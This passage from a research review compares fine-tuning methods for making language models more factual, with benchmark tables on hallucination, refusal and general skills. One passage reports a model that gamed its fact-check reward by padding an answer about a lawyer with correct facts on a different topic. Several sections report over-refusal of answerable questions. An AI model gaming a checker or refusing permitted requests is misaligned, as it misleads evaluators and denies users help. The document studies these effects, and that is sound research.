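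A model trained with Recall Rewrite can still invent facts when it doesn't refuse to answer. In one case, it described Glaceon, a Pokémon without wings, as having them, and made 15 false claims about the character, compared with 4 from a model trained with ordinary SFT. Becker and colleagues conclude that the training makes the model guess less often but doesn't make its guesses more reliable.

### Questions that have no answer

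A model that refuses more should at least be better at recognising unanswerable questions. UnknownBench tests this with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones have false premises (FalseQA), are about invented concepts (NEC), or are real questions with some words replaced by invented ones (RefuNQ).

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that are for unanswerable questions. Because there are equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of answerable questions that the model refuses can be calculated from these two figures. Each cell gives the result for ordinary SFT, then for Recall Rewrite.

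| Question set | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Answerable questions refused (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.6, 64.1 | 83.1, 74.0 | 12, 23 | 72.6, 70.8 | 67.4, 68.7 |
| NEC | 43.9, 66.3 | 79.0, 71.4 | 12, 27 | 66.1, 69.9 | 56.4, 68.8 |
| RefuNQ | 50.7, 79.1 | 67.7, 62.6 | 24, 47 | 63.3, 65.9 | 58.0, 69.9 |

Recall Rewrite refused many more unanswerable questions, but also about twice as many answerable ones, including nearly half of those in RefuNQ. Becker and colleagues emphasise that it had the best F1 score of the compared methods on all three sets. F1 is a generous measure here, because a model that refused every question would score 66.7, with 100% recall and 50% precision. Recall Rewrite scored only 2 to 3 points higher.

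Accuracy, which gives equal weight to refusing an unanswerable question and attempting an answerable one, changed much less. It fell by 1.8 points on FalseQA and rose by 3.8 on NEC and 2.6 on RefuNQ. Recall Rewrite therefore seems to make the model slightly better at telling the two kinds of question apart, and to make it refuse both much more often.

The model trained on only known claims did better still, with F1 scores of 70.4, 74.1 and 71.9. The models trained on data where half or none of the claims were known caught about as many invented concepts as the ordinary methods, but with lower precision. As with biographies, the trained refusals were useful only when the rest of the data contained facts the model knew.

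*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3B model to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 35.7% to 89.3%. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%, and it attempted only 43.6% of them. Before this training, the 3B model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions it later declined. A 7B model trained the same way showed the same pattern. The developers designed this training for somewhat different tasks, where it might work better.

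### Effects on general skills

Becker and colleagues also tested programming (HumanEval+), school mathematics (GSM8K), following precise formatting instructions (IFEval), and multiple-choice questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Training answers | Average | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 69.8 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| FLAME | 69.4 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
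| UNIT_cut | 68.5 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 68.2 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 68.9 | 84.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 55.5 |

None of the methods caused a large loss. Recall Rewrite's average fell by 0.9 points, less than UNIT_cut's or Evidence Rewrite's. Its programming score didn't fall, although nearly a third of the refusals in its training data had replaced answers containing code.

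Refusals explain Recall Rewrite's loss to ordinary SFT on IFEval. Recall Rewrite refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. On those 30, ordinary SFT followed the instructions 66.7% of the time and Recall Rewrite 13.3%, presumably because a refusal can satisfy an instruction such as "use no commas" by accident. On the 504 prompts where Recall Rewrite's answer contained no refusal, the two models scored almost the same, at 56.5% and 56.3%.

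One of the refused prompts asked for a joke about a man who works for the US tax agency, which requires hardly any factual knowledge. Another asked for a short essay on the 2000 US presidential election. The model trained with ordinary SFT passed that test because its essay's title had the right format, although the essay wrongly called George W. Bush the incumbent. Some of the measured loss therefore comes from withholding answers that a user might have been better off without.

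The cause of the 2.3-point drop in mathematics is less certain. The ordinary model solved 102 problems that Recall Rewrite's model missed, the reverse happened on 71, and neither model refused any. Recall Rewrite's errors were ordinary slips, such as working out a tip but forgetting to add it to the bill. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation in training. If the two finished models were equally good, an imbalance of 102 to 71 would arise by chance only about once in 50 times, so this particular model is probably slightly worse. But all four alternatives scored below ordinary SFT, and FLAME lost exactly as much, so the recall filter is an unlikely cause. Repeated training runs would show whether the drop comes from random variation.

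These benchmarks also don't measure how useful the answers are to the person asking, and Becker and colleagues ran no test like AlpacaEval. This is a serious gap for methods that work partly by leaving things out of answers, particularly since Wu and colleagues found that UNIT_cut made Llama's answers less informative.

### Adjusting the filter

A developer can make Recall Rewrite stricter or more lenient by changing how many consistent answers it requires to count a claim as known. Becker and colleagues tried five settings, each with 100 refusals in the training data. UNIT_cut is included for comparison.

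| Rule for a known claim | Knowledge-dependent claims kept (%) | WildHalu FActScore | WildHalu supported claims | Biography FActScore | Biography supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on contradictions | 84.7 | 78.4 | 6,877 | 42.9 | 3,870 |
| One entailing question is enough | 83.2 | 78.9 | 6,603 | 45.3 | 3,854 |
| Standard rule | 79.4 | 82.1 | 6,006 | 49.7 | 2,989 |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3 | 82.6 | 5,312 | 49.3 | 2,802 |
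| Three questions, both answers entailing | 53.6 | 81.1 | 5,206 | 53.2 | 3,198 |
| UNIT_cut | – | 79.4 | 8,111 | 43.1 | 5,043 |

The two lenient rules gave more supported claims but lower scores than the standard rule. On WildHalu, UNIT_cut did better than both lenient rules on both measures, so there is little reason to run the recall questions and then apply a lenient rule.

Making the filter stricter had less predictable effects. Forbidding all contradictions removed a further 17% of the knowledge-dependent claims but hardly changed either score. This suggests the model knew many of those claims and the contradictions came from vague questions. The strictest rule did worse than the standard one on both measures for WildHalu, but better on both for biographies. Only one model was trained per setting, so some of these differences are probably noise.

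The number of refusals in the training data affects the biography score more than the filter setting does. Reducing the number from 302 to 100 changed the score by 26.7 points, while scores across the five filter settings differ by at most 10.3 points. A developer has to choose both before training because the finished model has no setting for caution, so changing either one requires another training run.

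### Limits of the comparison

The main comparison covers one small base model and one small dataset. Becker and colleagues repeated ordinary SFT and Recall Rewrite on OLMo 3 7B with broadly similar results, but they ran the test of known shares only on Qwen3-4B. A larger model would know more of the claims in Open Assistant, so any of these methods should have fewer unknown claims to remove. The data also include only the first exchange of each conversation, so the results don't cover answers to follow-up questions.

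In both factual tests, the model describes a single named thing. Users also ask for comparisons, explanations and advice, where a wrong fact may matter more and a refusal may be less acceptable. Recall Rewrite's biography score would matter much less for an assistant that rarely gets questions about obscure people.

The official Qwen3-4B Instruct model shows that frequent refusals don't have to come with short answers. It refused to write 243 biographies, nearly as many as Recall Rewrite, but made 6,100 supported claims in the rest, compared with Recall Rewrite's 2,561. Its biographies were also slightly more accurate, with 60.5% of claims supported. It was trained on much more data and went through several more training stages, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the differences.

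The automatic checking adds uncertainty to all the scores. For example, the checker accepted 15 claims in the ordinary model's answer about the character Glaceon and rejected only 4. Yet the answer gave Glaceon the wrong type and origin, and Becker and colleagues call the description largely fabricated.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested the reliability of a similar checker by having two people label 300 claims. The two agreed with each other on only 78% of the claims they both judged. Where they agreed, their labels matched the checker's for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many "unsupported" claims may therefore have been true.

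The choice of evidence affects the scores even more. When the same study checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for models that wrote full answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. That checker counted missing evidence as a failure, whereas Becker and colleagues leave out claims that the evidence doesn't settle, so their scores should be less sensitive to gaps in Wikipedia. But the 20-point drop is more than twice Recall Rewrite's gain of about 8 points on the people both models wrote about.

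## Whether the gains survive preference training

Most developers follow SFT with preference training, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well, usually on helpfulness. Judges of helpfulness tend to prefer long, detailed answers, and each added detail could be wrong. A model that learned caution in SFT could lose it at this stage.

Lin and colleagues found that using DPO to make their ordinary SFT model more helpful lowered its accuracy on biographies. The DPO model won 72.9% of comparisons with the original, but its average biography gained 3.5 supported claims and 8.2 unsupported ones, and its FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. The same training raised the score on fact-seeking AlpacaEval instructions from 38.6 to 41.6, so the effect depends on the prompts.

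In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-8B, which was already trained as an assistant, and trained it further with rewards from a language model that judged overall quality. The average share of false claims in its biographies and WildHalu answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

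### FLAME's second stage

FLAME's answer is to score accuracy separately from helpfulness.

1. The SFT model writes four answers to each of 20,000 new instructions, which Llama-2-Chat 70B supplied.
2. The same model grades each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, three times, and FLAME averages the grades. The best and worst answers to an instruction form a helpfulness pair.
3. For fact-seeking instructions, one small model splits the same answers into claims and another checks each claim against ten Wikipedia passages. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims form a factuality pair.
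4. FLAME drops a factuality pair if the two helpfulness grades differ by more than 0.5. Otherwise the model might learn to prefer thin answers because they contain fewer errors.
5. The SFT model trains with DPO on a mixture of 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs.

For an instruction x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] ).

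Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under a copy frozen at the start of training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β, 0.1 in FLAME, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Both answers in every pair come from the model itself, so this stage follows the same principle as FLAME's SFT stage. However, the factuality scores are rough. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors the checker found, the correlation with a human ranking was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement.

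### Separating the two stages

Lin and colleagues trained models with each stage changed alone and with both changed. The win rates compare each model with the one in the first row. Each pair of claim counts gives the number of supported claims per answer, then the number of unsupported claims.

| SFT answers | DPO pairs | Win rate (%) | FActScore, biographies | Claims, biographies | FActScore, fact-seeking AlpacaEval | Claims, fact-seeking AlpacaEval |
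|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpfulness | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6, 35.0 | 41.6 | 22.9, 34.6 |
| FLAME | Helpfulness | 50.4 | 46.3 | 24.0, 28.7 | 43.9 | 21.6, 28.8 |
| Human | Both kinds | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7, 30.3 | 45.0 | 23.1, 28.7 |
| FLAME | Both kinds | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9, 28.5 | 48.7 | 24.1, 25.5 |
| Human | Factuality | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8, 23.9 | 48.2 | 17.5, 19.0 |

On biographies, changing only the SFT answers raised the score by 4.0 points, and adding only the factuality pairs raised it by 2.6. On the AlpacaEval instructions, the factuality pairs helped more, raising the score by 3.4 points compared with 2.3 for the SFT answers. The differences are small, and with 183 and 241 prompts, this reversal could be chance. Changing both stages gave the best result on both sets. Compared with the standard recipe, the full method added about one supported claim per answer and removed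 6.5 unsupported claims per biography and 9.1 per AlpacaEval answer. Helpfulness did not clearly change, with a win rate of 51.2%.

Most of the SFT gain survived DPO. On biographies, FLAME's SFT model led the ordinary one by 4.8 points before DPO, by 4.0 after DPO on helpfulness pairs, and by 3.0 when both models also had factuality pairs. On the AlpacaEval instructions, the lead was 2.8 points before DPO, 2.3 with helpfulness pairs, and 3.7 with both kinds of pairs.

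This test does not isolate the effect of the SFT answers. The SFT model also writes and grades the answers in the DPO pairs, so a more accurate SFT model changes the DPO data too. In the later retraining of the 70B models, there was almost no SFT gain on biographies for DPO to preserve.

DPO also lowered FLAME's accuracy on biographies, from 49.5 after SFT to 47.9. The finished model made 6.0 more supported claims and 9.0 more unsupported claims per biography than it did after SFT. Training on factuality pairs alone avoided much of this growth in length, but the resulting model won only 40.8% of its comparisons.

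The factuality pairs work best when FLAME limits them to fact-seeking instructions. Using them for every instruction, after ordinary SFT, raised the biography score from 44.9 to 46.8 but cut the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Lin and colleagues also tried checking only the sentences that a classifier judged factual, to skip openings such as "Of course", but the score fell to 42.9, probably because the classifier made too many mistakes.

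### Recall Rewrite against a full training recipe

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with the official OLMo 3 7B models released after each training stage: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Recall Rewrite used only SFT on the small Open Assistant dataset. As before, FActScore counts refusals as fully supported.

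| OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu FActScore | WildHalu refusals | Biography FActScore | Share supported, biographies (%) | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 75.6 | 7 | 34.7 | 30.7 | 4,638 | 9 |
| Official, after DPO | 76.5 | 25 | 66.3 | 45.7 | 5,230 | 200 |
| Official, after RLVR | 78.4 | 29 | 72.4 | 51.8 | 4,860 | 229 |
| Ordinary SFT, Open Assistant | 75.8 | 6 | 35.2 | 37.3 | 5,347 | 3 |
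| Recall Rewrite, Open Assistant | 82.5 | 40 | 56.6 | 47.3 | 3,730 | 120 |

On WildHalu, Recall Rewrite beat every official version. On biographies, it scored 15.8 points below the final official version, but most of that gap comes from refusals. Excluding refusals, the official model would average about 49 and Recall Rewrite about 43. Recall Rewrite also wrote biographies of 109 more people.

The biographies differ more than these scores suggest. The final official model declined more often than the Recall Rewrite model but made many more claims when it did answer. Its biographies averaged about 18 supported and 17 unsupported claims, compared with about 10 and 11 for Recall Rewrite.

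The official results also show that preference training needn't make a model less accurate. Between SFT and DPO, the number of supported claims in biographies rose by 13%. Unsupported claims fell by roughly 40%, largely because the model refused to write about 191 more people. On WildHalu, where it refused less, the share of supported claims fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%.

The official models trained on different and much more varied data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any stage. Becker and colleagues did not apply DPO or RLVR to the Recall Rewrite model, and they leave open whether the gains would be additive.

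### Preference pairs with the wrong sentences left out

In a FLAME factuality pair, the preferred answer usually still contains errors, and the rejected one contains true statements. DPO makes those errors more probable and those true statements less probable. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by labelling each sentence as correct or false. An answer's log probability is the sum of its sentences' log probabilities, so the method keeps only the terms for correct sentences in the preferred answer and false sentences in the rejected one.

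Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs of its own answers to 8,046 questions. On new questions of the same type, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO without the mask. However, the same checker was used to select the training pairs and score this test. On an independent check with FActScore, the gain was much smaller, from 19.4 to 25.6.

On biographies, which were absent from the training data, the score rose from 30.3 to 39.4. The average number of false claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of true claims also fell by more than a quarter, from 16.8 to 12.2. An earlier method using ordinary DPO scored 38.0 and kept 15.9 true claims, so on this test masking improved accuracy by only 1.4 points over that method and left 3.7 fewer true claims per biography.

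Gu and colleagues also varied the source of the preference pairs. The share of correct sentences reached only 59.4% with pairs from a different model. It fell to 39.4%, below where it started, when Llama had written the preferred answers while reading a reference document. Lin and colleagues' pilot had a similar result with Wikipedia passages, so two studies suggest that unfamiliar facts can reduce accuracy in preference training as well as in SFT. Length may have contributed to the drop, because the model trained on document-based answers wrote more than twice as many sentences as the original model.

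### Rewarding answers as the model writes them

DPO usually works from a fixed set of answers, which become out of date as the model changes. Online reinforcement learning samples new ones throughout training. In the common method GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and answer i with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

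Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The model never has to copy a human answer, and training penalizes its errors.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward of +1 for a correct short answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an average reward of 2p − 1, so guessing is better than refusing only when p is above one half. If refusals get the same reward as wrong answers, guessing is never worse than refusing.

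They compared this with several kinds of SFT. One, R-Tuning, samples 256 answers to each training question and replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" if all 256 are wrong. The table gives averages over four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieval.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
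| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| RL, refusals penalised like errors | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Ordinary SFT did worst, turning refusals and some correct answers into wrong ones. R-Tuning and TruthRL refused about equally often, but R-Tuning reduced correct answers by 12.2 points and TruthRL by only 1.1. This is strong evidence that, for short questions, rewarding a model's answers is a better way to teach it when to refuse than writing refusals into its SFT data.

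Continual sampling seems to reduce wrong answers. In tests with retrieved documents, DPO left 51.1% of answers wrong. Repeating DPO with new pairs lowered the error rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. TruthRL had an error rate of 18.8%.

Long answers need a different reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues give an answer 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. An answer with 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, therefore earns the reward only 36% of the time, so training strongly favors dropping doubtful claims. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages dropping everything else. When this penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

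With this reward, Qwen3-8B's average share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 to 8.6). Its AlpacaEval score fell by less than a point. This is a much better trade-off than Mask-DPO's, although the two studies used different models and checkers.

A model can also learn to score well on the fact check without answering the question. When asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, an early model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) said little about him and filled its answer with correct facts about immigration law. The paper's final reward is the share of supported claims plus a 0.1 bonus if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. Without the bonus, the judge preferred the trained model's answer in only 43.5% of comparisons with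 the original.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average over six prompt sets | Share supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on its own most accurate answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| The same SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| The same SFT, then online RL | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The SFT stage resembles FLAME's but adds a fact-check. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest share of supported claims. This training gained 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. Online RL added another 12.2 points and raised the number of supported claims above its original level.

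### What is left for SFT to do

Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by SFT on the most accurate of eight answers it had generated. This reduced the share of false claims by only 1.0 percentage point, compared with 24.4 for online RL. These results make careful SFT data look less important, but all these experiments started from finished assistants, whose developers may already have matched the training data to the model's knowledge. Meta probably did so for Llama 3.1, using knowledge probing.

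Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether SFT is needed. Their method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the base model and makes a checklist of the claims that Wikipedia supports. KLCF then rewards the model for covering these claims, whereas Evidence Rewrite turns such claims into training answers. KLCF also uses a small model, trained on the checked claims, to score the truth of the rest of the answer.

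KLCF raised FActScore from 46.8 to 61.2 when applied directly to the base model Qwen2.5-14B. When it was applied after SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the score reached only 55.7. Li and colleagues conclude that skipping SFT gives better results because SFT makes the model forget facts.

Their other results don't support such a general conclusion. On all three other benchmarks, the share of supported claims was 3 to 8 points higher for the model with SFT. When they applied a version of KLCF to the official Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had been through SFT, it scored 65.0, higher than the model that skipped SFT. Changing the reward weights also moved the score between 48.8 and 69.6, far more than changing the starting point did. And the SFT answers came from another model, so anyone who argues for careful SFT data would expect a poor result.

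Keeping an SFT stage has practical advantages. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues could run online RL without one, but found that including it made training more stable and improved the answers. Checking answers during training also takes a lot of compute. They used 32 Nvidia H100 chips for this alone, even after cutting the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. In Becker and colleagues' test, Recall Rewrite needed far less compute, but accuracy on the questions the model didn't refuse improved much less.

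SFT also affects what later training can reinforce. GRPO can reward a refusal only if the model sometimes refuses, and Chen, Asai and colleagues say that their method relies on the starting model's ability to express uncertainty. In Wei and colleagues' test, SFT on reference answers removed all refusals. Such a model would give online RL almost no refusals to reward. A model trained with Recall Rewrite would give it many, including some needless ones that the reward could correct. Nobody has trained both kinds of model with the same online RL to see whether the difference lasts.
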